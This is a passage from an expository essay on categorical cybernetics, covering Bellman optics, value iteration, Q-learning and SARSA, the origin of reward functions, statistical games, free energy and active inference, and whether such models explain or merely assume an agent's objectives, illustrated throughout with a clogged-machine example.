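The discount factor can change which policy is best. Suppose a machine earns 2 points a day when it is clear and 1 point when it is clogged. The operator of a clogged machine can run it as it is, or spend a day clearing it, which earns nothing. A cleared machine stays clear. At γ = 0.9, running the clogged machine forever is worth 10, and clearing it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. At γ = 0.4, running it is worth about 1.67 and clearing it about 1.33. The preference reverses at γ = 0.5.

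### Composing with a Bellman optic

A value function takes a situation and returns a real number, so it is a costate on (S, ℝ). Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, use this fact to describe dynamic programming, a family of methods for computing good policies when the transitions and rewards are known. For each policy π they construct an optic from (S, ℝ) to (S, ℝ). If nothing is random, it is a lens with these two maps:

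- forward, s ↦ f(s, π(s));
- backward, (s, v) ↦ U(s, π(s)) + γv.

The forward map moves the system one step. The backward map takes the value v of the next situation, discounts it and adds today's reward. Carrying a costate V back through this lens by the usual rule gives

V'(s) = U(s, π(s)) + γV(f(s, π(s))).

Control theorists call the step from V to V' a Bellman operator, so we can call the lens a Bellman optic. As Riu (2024) puts it, Bellman operators take a value function for future situations and return one for present situations.

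With one situation, the backward map is v ↦ 1 + 0.9v. Starting from 0, repeated composition gives 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.439 and so on towards 10. Starting from 100, it gives 91, 82.9, 75.61 and so on, also towards 10. Dynamic programmers call each step "value improvement". Each step makes the estimate more accurate and leaves the policy unchanged, so the drop from 100 to 91 counts as an improvement.

In the first section, the inspector's rule at the far end shaped every derived objective upstream. Here the costate at the far end is only an initial guess, and its influence shrinks by a tenth with each composition, so less than 1% remains after 44 compositions. The reward and the discount factor persist because the backward map applies them at every step. Iteration therefore computes the value function, but the modeller has to choose the reward and discount factor. If the modeller changes the reward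 to 2, iteration converges to 20, and if the modeller instead changes the discount factor to 0.5, it converges to 2.

Composition alone doesn't guarantee convergence. With a discount factor of 1, the sequence from 0 would run 1, 2, 3 without limit. The standard proof for discount factors below 1 shows that each step shrinks the largest gap between any two value functions. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto wanted to derive this from the structure of optics but did not know whether it was possible.

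Random transitions require a mixed optic, whose forward and backward maps come from different categories. The forward map returns a random next situation, and the backward map takes expected values. For example, if clearing the machine works only half the time, the value of trying until it works satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5V), so V is about 16.4.

### Choosing a policy

A value function does not require a choice. The system with one situation and one action has a value of 10 but nothing to decide, so its value is just a forecast. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) treats such cases as prediction problems and suggests that "observer" may be a better word than "agent" for the system.

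Choice enters with policy improvement, the other half of dynamic programming. We leave the action open by using a lens from (S × A, ℝ) to (S, ℝ). Carrying V back through it gives the action-value function

Q(s, a) = U(s, a) + γV(f(s, a)),

and the new policy picks an action that maximises Q in each situation.

Value iteration alternates between the two halves. For the machine, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an initial costate of 0, it gives the following numbers.

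| Round | Run the clogged machine | Clear it | New value when clogged | New value when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 |
| Limit | 17.2 | 18 | 18 | 20 |

The preferred action changes in the third round, when the costate covers enough future days for a clear machine to repay the lost day.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto applied argmax separately from the optics in their 2022 paper, and in 2024 they explained that this is unavoidable, because no optic produces policy improvement by carrying a costate back. A lens uses the costate only at the output its forward map produces, whereas argmax has to compare the outputs of all the actions. Open games with agency have the same division, since the arena carries the payoffs and a selection relation determines the choice.

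The choice rule, like a selection relation, determines whether the agent maximizes or minimizes. In the 2022 paper's example of a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, the backward map adds up discounted costs exactly as it would add up rewards.

### An environment that remembers

Dynamic programming needs the functions f and U in advance. Reinforcement learning deals with systems that have to discover them by acting, so it needs surroundings that respond over many rounds. The pair (h, k) that surrounds an open game supplies one observation and one payoff function, which is enough for a single round. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto replace it with an iteration context, which has three parts:

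1. a starting observation, together with a starting value for the environment's memory;
2. a continuation, which takes the agent's action and the memory and returns feedback and an updated memory;
3. an iterator, which turns the updated memory, and any feedback the agent passes upstream, into the next round's observation and memory.

The memory records whether the machine is clogged. The agent observes a clogged machine and clears it. The continuation returns a reward of 0 and changes the memory to "clear". In the next round, the iterator shows the agent a clear machine, and the agent earns 2.

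Suppose instead that nothing the agent does carries over, so the machine is clogged again every morning. Clearing it would earn 0 each day and running it would earn 1, so the agent should never clear it. The daily rewards for a clogged machine are the same in both versions, and clearing is worthwhile only if it affects later days. In a bandit problem, actions have no effect on later rounds. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto obtain this case by making the continuation's output memory trivial. They also represent learning from a fixed dataset, using a continuation that returns recorded feedback whatever the agent does.

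An iteration context delivers rewards one at a time. It contains no discount factor and does not sum the rewards, so another part of the model has to combine them into a long-run objective.

### Agent, model and reward

That part is what Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call the model. It is also a lens, and its parameter is whatever the learner stores. In Q-learning this is a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each situation and action. The forward map turns the table into a policy, typically one that takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks at random in order to explore. The agent uses this policy to respond to the environment, and returns a sample consisting of the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s'. The backward map combines the sample with the table to compute a target,

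r + γ max Q(s', a'),

where the maximum is over the next actions a'. An update rule then moves the entry for (s, a) part of the way towards the target. With one situation, a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and steps that go halfway, the estimate runs 0, 0.5, 0.975, 1.426 and so on towards 10, the same limit as before.

SARSA, a related algorithm, uses the next action the agent actually takes, so its target is r + γQ(s', a'). This target uses the table only once, and Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto compute it by carrying Q back through a Bellman lens parameterised by the sample. The whole calculation then becomes the backward map of the larger lens, the model.

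The two algorithms can assign different values to the same action. Suppose the operator of the clogged machine picks an action at random one day in five. Q-learning assigns 17.2 to running the machine another day, because its target uses the value of the best next action, which is clearing. SARSA assigns about 17.1, because its target uses the action the operator actually takes next, and one time in ten that is running the clogged machine again.

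The value function is now both a costate in the Bellman lens and the parameter that the learner updates. Unlike a payoff function in a game, which comes from outside the player, this costate is the learner's own estimate. The reward comes from the environment, but the discount factor belongs to the model's backward map, so the long-run objective is split between the learner and its environment. For example, two learners can face the same machine and the same rewards, but the one with a discount factor of 0.9 will learn to clear the machine, while the one with a discount factor of 0.4 will learn to run it clogged.

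Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network and train it on a loss, the squared difference between the estimate and the target. This loss measures how accurate the estimate is, not how much reward the agent earns. In the case with one situation, the loss is zero if the reward is 1 and the estimate is 10, but an agent that earns no reward also has zero loss if its estimate is 0.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto are less clear about where the reward belongs. They list it as a core component of the agent, along with the policy, the value function and the model. But they define it as the environment's immediate response to an action, and their Markov decision process, which represents the environment, includes the function that generates it. Their constructions follow the definition, since the agent receives the reward as feedback from the environment. The list is defensible if "reward"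 means the signal the agent receives, but the rule that produces the signal still lies outside the agent. Dynamic programming is an exception, because the learner doesn't interact with the environment but has a perfect model of it, which includes a copy of the reward function.

### Why the agent does not set its own reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, treat anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors usually count as part of its environment, and so does the computation of its reward, even if it happens inside the robot's body. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed and still find them hard to obtain, just as a person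 can know how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

Their reason is that the reward defines the task. Suppose the operator could award himself any score from 0 to 2 each day, whatever the machine did. He could give himself 2 every day, and the value would be 20 whether he cleared the machine or not, so the rewards would give him no reason to prefer one way of running the machine to another.

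This convention specifies what a reward does in a model, but it doesn't explain why a system has one reward function and not another. In Sutton and Barto's examples, a designer usually chooses the reward function to suit an existing goal. They advise rewarding a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces, because otherwise it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. More than one reward function can express the same goal. To train a system to balance a pole, a designer can give it 1 point for every step on which the pole stays up, or use discounting and deduct a point each time the pole falls. Either way, the system does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

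Sutton and Barto also state the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising reward is not enough when the agent's current observation omits something relevant to the future. For example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes down addresses in a notebook he always carries. They accept that such behaviour may eventually increase reward but deny that reward explains it well, because the benefit comes late and standard learning methods treat the missing information as noise. They propose a second principle, coherence, a drive towards a good fit between agent and environment. Their argument is conceptual and leaves most of the mathematics to later work. If they are right, a model needs a second objective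 besides reward, and the origin of the reward function remains a separate problem.

### Rewards selected by fitness

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue that the usual picture of rewards coming from the outside world is seriously misleading for animals, because an animal's reward signals come from its own body, for example from its dopamine system. They therefore divide the learner's environment into an external part and an internal part, and put the source of reward in the internal part. This is consistent with the textbook convention that reward comes from outside the learner, although its source is inside the organism.

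They then define what makes one reward function better than another. The definition starts with a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution over environments and a fitness function F. An agent with reward function r lives in an environment drawn from the distribution and produces a history h, which F scores. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

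r* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over the candidates r.

In one experiment, a simulated agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a unit of fitness for each step it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Each agent used Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

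The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though the fitness function did not. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on fitness also penalised thirst. But agents with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst didn't eat often enough.

A second experiment put food in boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing the agent did in that time could increase its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes. Agents with this reward function practised opening them and were ready to eat when the food appeared, while agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then.

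The researchers searched all the candidate rewards in small simulated worlds, so the results show that fitness can favour such rewards, not that animals acquired theirs this way. The results also depend on the learner, because a reward that differs from fitness helps by compensating for slow learning or short-sightedness. It would help much less if the agent already knew how to maximise fitness.

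In the clogged machine example, suppose fitness is the total points earned over 100 days and the learner has a discount factor of 0.4. If its rewards equal the points, it runs the clogged machine every day and its fitness is 100. If it also receives a reward of 0.5 for clearing the machine, clearing is worth 1.83 to it, while never clearing is worth at most 1.67. It therefore clears the machine on the first day, and its fitness rises to 198, even though clearing itself earns no points.

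This explains the inner reward, but only by assuming an outer objective, the fitness function F. F appears in the definition of r*, and the researchers have to supply it before the search can begin. In terms of lenses, the reward function becomes a parameter, expected fitness is the feedback on it, and argmax is the selection relation, so fitness has the role that reward had in the original decision process.

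A different fitness function would select different rewards. In the experiment with food and water, Singh and colleagues measured fitness by counting the steps the agent spent without hunger. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the winner did, and one of them would have won if fitness had counted steps without thirst instead. For animals, the fitness function stands for reproductive success, which the framework also takes as an input. Another search could select the fitness function, but that search would need its own standard for comparing candidates.

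## Losses that depend on beliefs: statistical games and active inference

The fitness functions in the previous section scored what happened over an organism's lifetime but not its beliefs, even though an organism that misjudges its situation will often act badly. Toby St Clere Smithe, who applies category theory to models of the brain, scores beliefs directly. *Compositional Active Inference I* (Smithe, 2022) defines lenses that predict observations and then update beliefs, and attaches a score to each lens.

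### Bayesian lenses

Suppose the operator from the previous section can't see whether the machine is clogged but has a warning lamp. The lamp comes on with probability 0.8 if the machine is clogged and 0.2 if it is clear. The lamp is a channel, a function from X to Y whose output is random. The operator also has a prior, a probability distribution over the machine's condition, which gives 0.5 to each possibility.

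If the lamp comes on, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the machine is clogged:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The new distribution, 0.8 for clogged and 0.2 for clear, is the posterior.

A Bayesian lens from (X, A) to (Y, B) has two parts:

- a forward channel from X to Y, which makes predictions;
- a backward map, which takes a prior on X and returns a channel from B to A.

In most of Smithe's examples, A is X and B is Y. The backward map then takes a prior and an observation and returns an updated belief. The prior is a distribution over x, whereas the backward map in an ordinary lens receives the value of x that the forward map used. A distribution is used here because the system has no access to the true value.

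When two Bayesian lenses compose, the second uses the first's prediction as its prior. Suppose the operator sees the lamp through a camera that misreports it one time in ten, and the camera shows the lamp on. The operator's prior for the lamp being on is 0.5, so the second lens raises it to 0.9. The probability that the machine is clogged, computed by the first lens, is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Applying Bayes' rule once to the camera and lamp together also gives 0.74. Smithe proves that exact updates always compose this way, except perhaps after observations to which the model gave probability zero. A system with a layered model can therefore update one layer at a time.

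### Scoring an update

Exact updating often takes too much computation, because Bayes' rule adds up the probability of the observation under every hypothesis. Real systems therefore approximate, and some approximations are better than others. A statistical game is a Bayesian lens together with a fitness function, which assigns a score to the lens in each context.

The context of a statistical game consists of a prior and a continuation, as in an open game, but the continuation takes the system's prediction and returns observations from the world instead of payoffs. The fitness function that scores the update is part of the game, so changing the environment changes the data but not how the update is judged.

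One such standard is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an approximate belief q and an exact posterior p, it is

D(q, p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. Suppose the operator responds to a lit lamp with the belief 0.6 for clogged and 0.4 for clear. With natural logarithms, the loss is

0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) ≈ −0.173 + 0.277 ≈ 0.105.

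The loss is zero only if the two beliefs agree. Swapping q and p changes it to about 0.092, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense.

The same answer can be good or bad depending on the prior. If the operator had started with a probability of 3/11 that the machine was clogged, 0.6 would be the exact posterior and the loss would be zero. If the operator had started at 0.9, the exact posterior would be about 0.97, and answering 0.6 would give a loss of about 0.79.

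The score also depends on how often each observation actually occurs. Suppose the operator's rule is exact when the lamp is off and returns 0.6/0.4 when it is on. If the lamp is on half the time, as the operator's model predicts, the average loss is 0.052. If the lamp is on 90% of the time, the average loss is 0.094, although the prior and the rule are the same. Smithe defines the score on contexts because a modeller can't rate an approximation in isolation.

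*Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* (Smithe, 2023) simplifies the definition by making the loss a function of the prior and a single observation, without averaging over the world's data. With the prior fixed, the loss is a costate on observations. The lens carries beliefs backward rather than the value of this costate, unlike in earlier sections, where it carried payoffs back.

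In a two-stage game, the total loss is the later stage's loss on the observation plus the earlier stage's expected loss on what the later stage infers. Smithe notes that this rule resembles the Bellman equation, which the value functions in the previous section satisfy. But relative entropy doesn't follow the rule under ordinary composition, which discards beliefs about the variable between the stages. Suppose the lamp measures pressure, and pressure has nothing to do with clogging. If the operator's belief about pressure is 0.6/0.4 when the posterior is 0.8/0.2, the final belief about clogging can still be exact, so its loss is zero, but the sum over stages is 0.105. Smithe's 2023 construction keeps the belief about pressure in the result, which makes the loss on the result equal the sum over stages.

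Like a payoff costate, a statistical game doesn't specify whether high scores are good. In Smithe's 2022 examples, a system that estimates a model by maximum likelihood should raise its fitness function, whereas one that approximates a posterior should lower it. The 2023 paper treats every score as a loss and puts a minus sign in front of the log-likelihood, but the instruction to lower the loss is still not a component of the game.

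### Free energy

To compute the relative entropy above, we needed the exact posterior, which the approximation was supposed to spare us. Free energy avoids this problem. For a prior π, an observation y and a belief q, it is

F = D(q, π) − Σ q(x) log c(y|x),

where c(y|x) is the probability of y if x is true. The first term measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and the second measures how poorly the belief accounts for the observation. For the operator's 0.6/0.4, they are about 0.020 and 0.778, so F is about 0.798.

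Free energy also equals the relative entropy from q to the exact posterior, minus the log of the observation's probability under the model. The lit lamp has probability 0.5 under the model, so the free energy is 0.105 + 0.693, again 0.798. The second term doesn't depend on q, so if the model is fixed, the exact posterior is the belief with the lowest free energy.

If the system can also change its model, the two losses can move in opposite directions, as Smithe acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose the operator decides that a clogged machine always lights the lamp, raising that probability from 0.8 to 1, and keeps the belief at 0.6/0.4. Free energy falls from 0.798 to 0.664 because the lit lamp is now less surprising. But the relative entropy rises from 0.105 to 0.153 because the new model's posterior is further from 0.6/0.4.

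Smithe describes free energy as an upper bound on relative entropy because the log of a probability is never positive. The bound holds for the lamp, but it can fail for a continuous quantity, because a probability density can exceed 1.

The framework also doesn't single out free energy as the right objective. Smithe's 2022 paper includes games where the modeller chooses another divergence from the prior or another measure of fit. If the modeller doubles the divergence term in the example, the best belief when the lamp is lit gives probability 2/3 to clogged and 1/3 to clear, a smaller change from the prior than Bayes' rule prescribes.

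### The coherence condition

A statistical game scores updates but contains no process that improves them. Smithe (2021), in *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, had tried to tie the score to what a system does. The paper defines a cybernetic system as a dynamical realisation of a generalised open game, subject to a coherence condition. The open game specifies a task and a fitness function. The dynamical realisation includes a system, such as a brain or a computer, that has the same boundary as the game and an internal state that changes over time. It also includes a rule that turns each context of the game into an environment that changes over time.

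The coherence condition is meant to ensure that the running system plays the game well. In every context, the system and its surroundings together must have a fixed point, a state that they don't leave once they reach it. There must be a map from the states of this closed system to points that the fitness function can score, and the fixed point's score must compare suitably with that of an equilibrium strategy. For composite systems, the fixed point of the whole must also yield suitable fixed points of the parts.

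Smithe writes that this forces the system's behaviour to coincide with gradual improvement at the game. The condition as printed is much weaker, for three reasons:

- It says that the fixed point's fitness is at most that of the equilibrium strategy. If fitness is a loss, the fixed point does at least as well as the strategy. But the paper defines fitness as something to maximise, and on that reading a very poor fixed point would also pass.
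- It doesn't restrict the map from states to scores. A modeller could map every state to the optimal score, and any system with a fixed point would then qualify.
- It requires a fixed point to exist but doesn't require the system to approach it.

The last point matters because a system that improves its score and one that worsens it can share a fixed point, as the filter's two controllers did at p = 2.

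Smithe states that the definition covers both the free-energy account of the brain and variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to generate data and infer its hidden causes. The paper omits the proofs, and Smithe ends it by calling its definitions "substantially less elegant than they could be".

Later papers dropped the condition. In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe (2022) calls the earlier notion of dynamical realisation ill-defined and replaces it with the approximate inference doctrine, a functor from statistical games to dynamical systems. The system for a two-stage game must therefore be the composite of the systems for its stages. The definition doesn't mention fixed points or require the resulting systems to score well.

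Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference II*, constructs two doctrines from models in neuroscience. One produces systems that improve their beliefs in models with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, and the other produces systems that also learn the weights behind their predictions. Smithe constructs these systems to pursue their objective, but a doctrine need not produce systems that do. The paper leaves to future work the reverse problem of finding a game that a system could be playing, given its dynamics.

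### Preferences as expectations

Statistical games are meant to support active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as two ways of lowering free energy. A system perceives by changing its beliefs to fit its observations, and acts by changing the world so that its observations fit its expectations. The theory therefore represents a preference as a prior expectation. *Cyber Kittens* gives an example in which the context has a strong prior about what the system will sense, and the continuation returns the sensations that follow each action. The best response is to choose actions that make the expected sensations likely.

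Suppose the operator knows that the machine is clogged and expects, with probability 0.9, to see the lamp off. Clearing the machine would keep the lamp off with probability 0.8, while leaving it clogged would do so with probability 0.2. We can score each action by the relative entropy from the predicted lamp readings to the expected ones. Clearing the machine scores about 0.04 and leaving it clogged scores about 1.36, so the operator clears it.

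In this example, the preference is in the state that closes the input end of the model, and the continuation at the output end only returns what happens. In an open game, the goal is instead in the payoff function, which closes the output end.

Smithe says that in the free-energy framework both perception and action emerge from optimising a single quantity. That quantity can be reduced in two ways, so something else must determine which one occurs. If the operator expects the lamp to be off with probability 0.9 and it is on, the surprise is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Clearing the machine would reduce the surprise to about 0.1 if the lamp then went off. The operator could instead start expecting the lamp to be on with probability 0.8, which would reduce the surprise to about 0.2 without clearing the machine. The expectation acts as a goal only if the operator doesn't revise it to fit the evidence.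 A strong prior keeps the expectation nearly fixed, so it can play the role that the fixed target played in supervised learning.

The single quantity also doesn't determine what to prefer. If the modeller changes only the expectation, to 0.9 for the lamp being on, the two actions swap scores and the operator leaves the machine clogged. The modeller has about as much freedom with a prior as with a payoff function, because they can turn any finite list of payoffs into a prior by raising e to the power of each payoff and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

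Defenders of active inference can reply that a living thing's expectations are not arbitrary. Smithe starts by observing that adaptive systems resist disturbances that would make their existence unsustainable. An animal that didn't expect a survivable body temperature and act to maintain it would soon die, so the animals we observe have expectations that suit their survival.

This reply is somewhat convincing for body temperature, but less so for preferences that make little difference to survival. It also doesn't apply to the lamp, because the machine's operator would survive either way. Where it does apply, it explains preferences by selection, like the account of evolved rewards in the previous section. It therefore relies on survival as a standard, which the free-energy calculation doesn't supply.

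### Goals as predicates

In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) proposes another way to state goals. His agent consists of a controller and a generative model that predicts how the surroundings will respond to the agent's actions. The controller updates the agent's beliefs and selects actions that minimise expected free energy, a forecast of how far the world will depart from the agent's expectations. Each component's outputs are the other's inputs, so they form a closed system that the agent can run forward to plan. The real surroundings are separate from the model and may behave differently from its predictions.

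Smithe describes priors over the model's states as additional data attached to the model, and defines a functor that removes only these priors. If such a prior expresses a preference, two agents can have the same model of the world but want different things.

Smithe treats a prior as a basic example of a predicate, a statement about a system that may be true or false, and suggests using richer predicates to specify goals and constraints. For example, the operator's goal could be that the machine is clear within two days and stays clear. A probability distribution over the machine's condition on a single day can't express this, because the goal concerns the order of events. He also mentions logics in which a predicate can hold to a degree, and a goal stated in such a logic would be closer to a loss.

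Whether a system satisfies a predicate can depend on its surroundings. An operator who clears the machine on the first day and then leaves it alone achieves the goal if a cleared machine stays clear, but not if it clogs again every morning. Smithe wants the logic to follow the connections between systems, so that a modeller can judge a goal or constraint in each set of surroundings. A high-level agent could then pass formal specifications down to the agents it manages.

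He presents this as a step towards safer artificial agents. The paper also gives policies types, as programming languages do for data, so that an automatic check can reject a plan containing an action that isn't available at that point. This check would catch an attempt to clear a machine while its cover was locked, but not a valid plan that led to a bad result. Predicates on goals and behaviour are supposed to cover that case.

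The 2024 paper proposes this in an extended abstract on work in progress, and it leaves the logic of goals undeveloped. It doesn't explain how a controller that minimises expected free energy would pursue a goal stated as a predicate. A designer could translate the predicate into a prior over whole sequences of events, but would then have to decide how improbable each failure should be, and those numbers would affect which risks the agent took.

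## Whether the objective is explained or assumed

In Smithe's proposal for structured active inference, a modeller can remove an agent's preferences and keep its model of the world. Modellers could do much the same to the players, learners and operators of earlier sections by swapping one payoff function, loss or reward for another. This suggests a sceptical argument about categorical cybernetics:

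1. Each model of a goal-directed system contains a payoff function, a loss, a selection relation or something similar, which the modeller supplies as data.
2. Nothing in the theory derives this objective from the rest of the system.
3. An account of goal-directedness must determine which systems have goals and what those goals are.
4. Categorical cybernetics therefore doesn't provide an account of goal-directedness.

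This argument is a reconstruction, not a published critique. Capucci came close to it when he complained that open games with agency contain no agents, but he was objecting to where choices are made, and his own version still takes its payoffs from outside.

The first premise follows from the definitions. Capucci and colleagues describe a process with a parameter port as having a control in the forward direction and an objective in the backward direction. They report that an objective function generally accompanies this pattern wherever it appears in cybernetics. This is an observation about examples, since the definition only requires some kind of feedback to travel backwards.

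They call a selection relation an abstraction of an agent's "personality" or "goals", and any relation of the right type qualifies. With two choices and two outcomes, win and lose, there are four functions from choices to outcomes, and therefore eight pairs of a choice and a function. A selection relation can include or omit each pair, so there are 2⁸ = 256 selection relations. Argmax, with winning ranked above losing, is one of them, and the theory gives it no special status over the others, which include argmin, the relation that accepts everything and the relation that accepts nothing.

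### What the rest of the model leaves open

The claim that nothing derives the objective needs more support. In the filtered machine from the first section, a run of 3 hours with a setting of p between 0 and 6 leaves 6 − p litres of waste. The controller receives the inspector's award minus a penalty of p²/4. Suppose we see the controller choose 5, and we know how the machine works and that the controller maximises. We still can't work out the inspector's rule:

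- The award could be p²/4, which the inspector can compute from the litres. This cancels the penalty, so the controller receives 0 at every setting, and every setting is optimal, including 5.
- The award could be p²/4 with a bonus of 1 if exactly 1 litre remains. The controller then receives 1 at a setting of 5 and 0 at every other setting, so 5 is the only optimum.

Any observed choice is optimal for some payoff. A constant payoff makes every choice optimal, and a payoff of 1 for the observed choice and 0 for the rest makes that choice uniquely optimal. If we don't know that the controller maximises, we can infer even less about its payoff, because maximising a function gives the same choices as minimising its negative.

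A machine can rule out some combinations of payoff and choice rule. Suppose the filter can remove at most 4 litres, so settings 4, 5 and 6 all leave 2 litres. The inspector's award is the same at all three settings, but the penalty is 4 points at setting 4 and 9 at setting 6, so no award can make a maximiser choose 6. A minimiser facing a constant award would choose 6, though, so the machine constrains the payoff and the choice rule only as a pair.

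The modeller can also move part of an objective from one component to another. So far the penalty has been part of the machine. The inspector could instead deduct it from the award. Or the machine and the inspector could both omit it, and the controller's selection relation could accept the setting with the highest award minus p²/4. If the basic award is 10 points minus one per litre, all three models have the solution p = 2.

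A modeller can absorb any lens between a selection relation and a payoff function into either one, as with the lens that added the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, without changing which outcomes the agent accepts. The models differ only when someone replaces a part:

| Where the penalty is | Setting chosen with the original parts | With a new inspector who awards 10 − 2y | With a new machine that has no penalty |
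|---|---|---|---|
| In the machine | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| In the inspector's rule | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| In the controller's selection relation | 2 | 4 | 2 |

An engineer could therefore find the penalty by replacing both the inspector and the machine, but not just by watching the original arrangement.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a related result about people. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. The observer must split the policy into a reward function and a planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner represents the person's skill and biases, and has roughly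 the role of a selection relation.

Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because one such planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward. They then describe three degenerate ways to split any policy. For an operator who clears the machine when it is clogged and runs it when it is clear, these are:

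- The reward is always 0, and the planner returns this policy for every reward function.
- The reward is 1 for clearing a clogged machine or running a clear one, and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for those two actions and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation is unlikely to select a realistic description of a person's biases and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the degenerate pairs contain little else, so they are among the simplest. A realistic description probably needs a longer program.

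Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the description's length, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal fairly well from someone who wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it. The result depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could give the realistic description the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state the result for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has made precise.

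They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. They compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be.

The theorem supports the sceptic only in part, because it concerns behaviour. Someone could read a Q-learning program's discount factor in its code, and categorical models do describe the insides of systems. But there is still no method for recovering objectives from those insides. Smithe left to future work the problem of finding a game that a given system could be playing.

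### Agency as a property of the model

One could also reject the demand that a theory identify which systems have goals. Capucci and colleagues wrote that agency is a property of the model of a system, and although they were not responding to this argument, their remark implies such a reply. If a modeller can describe the same process with or without a parameter port, it is a mistake to expect the mathematics to determine whether the process contains an agent. Probability theory likewise doesn't determine whether a particular coin is fair, and few people consider this a defect.

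This is a reasonable defence of the framework's aims, but making it means accepting the sceptic's conclusion, because a theory that leaves the choice of goals to the modeller doesn't explain those goals.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that any attribution of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of arbitrarily chosen commitments. One such commitment is where to draw the agent's boundary, since nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. If this is right, no theory could satisfy the sceptic's third premise, because whether a system has goals would always depend on the frame.

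*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and holds that genuine agency arises only in systems capable of the highest class. Even if this proposal succeeded, it would help determine which systems are agents, but not what they want.

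A property can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Velocity depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have rules for converting between frames. Pushing a selection relation along a lens is a conversion rule of this kind. The three models of the filter penalty put the objective in different places, and the rule explains why they all give a setting of 2. Unlike descriptions of motion in different frames, however, the three models make different predictions about what happens when someone replaces a part, so the choice between them is partly a question of fact, which experiments could settle.

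The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) also takes goals as given. It defines having preferences as selecting actions to bring about some states of the world and avoid others, and allows for preferences imposed by a designer or user. It proposes neural networks whose structure would guarantee that they act on the designer's preferences whatever they learn, although the guarantee would be only as good as the network's model of the world. The post leaves it to others to decide which states are good. It also says that the project would have to begin by studying how the preferences that actions optimise relate to the losses that machine learning optimises.

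### Objectives derived from other objectives

Composition derives the filter controller's objective from the inspector's rule and the workings of the machine, so the claim that nothing derives an objective is false if taken literally. The derived objective explains why the controller stops at 2 litres. Each extra litre removed is worth one point, and at p = 2 the penalty is also rising by one point per litre. But this explanation depends on the inspector's rule, which the modeller supplied.

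A model can omit the payoff function. In the coordination game with two predicting agents, each agent's outcome is the other's choice, so the model contains no separate scores. The selection relation remains, and the equilibria depend on it. If one agent tries to match and the other tries to differ, there are no equilibria, although the arena is the same.

Capucci's treatment of learners comes closer to deriving an objective from something else, because it obtains a selection relation from the learner's update rule, and an engineer could find that rule by inspecting the learner. But as we saw with the filter's two controllers, such a relation identifies only the states in which a learner can remain unchanged, not the direction in which it changes from other states.

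### Varying the continuation

A more promising reply distinguishes decisions from zero-player games. The moves accepted in a decision depend on the continuation, while a zero-player game, which Hedges compares to an automaton, is in equilibrium in every context. This suggests testing whether a system is a chooser by keeping the history fixed, varying the continuation and checking whether the accepted choices change.

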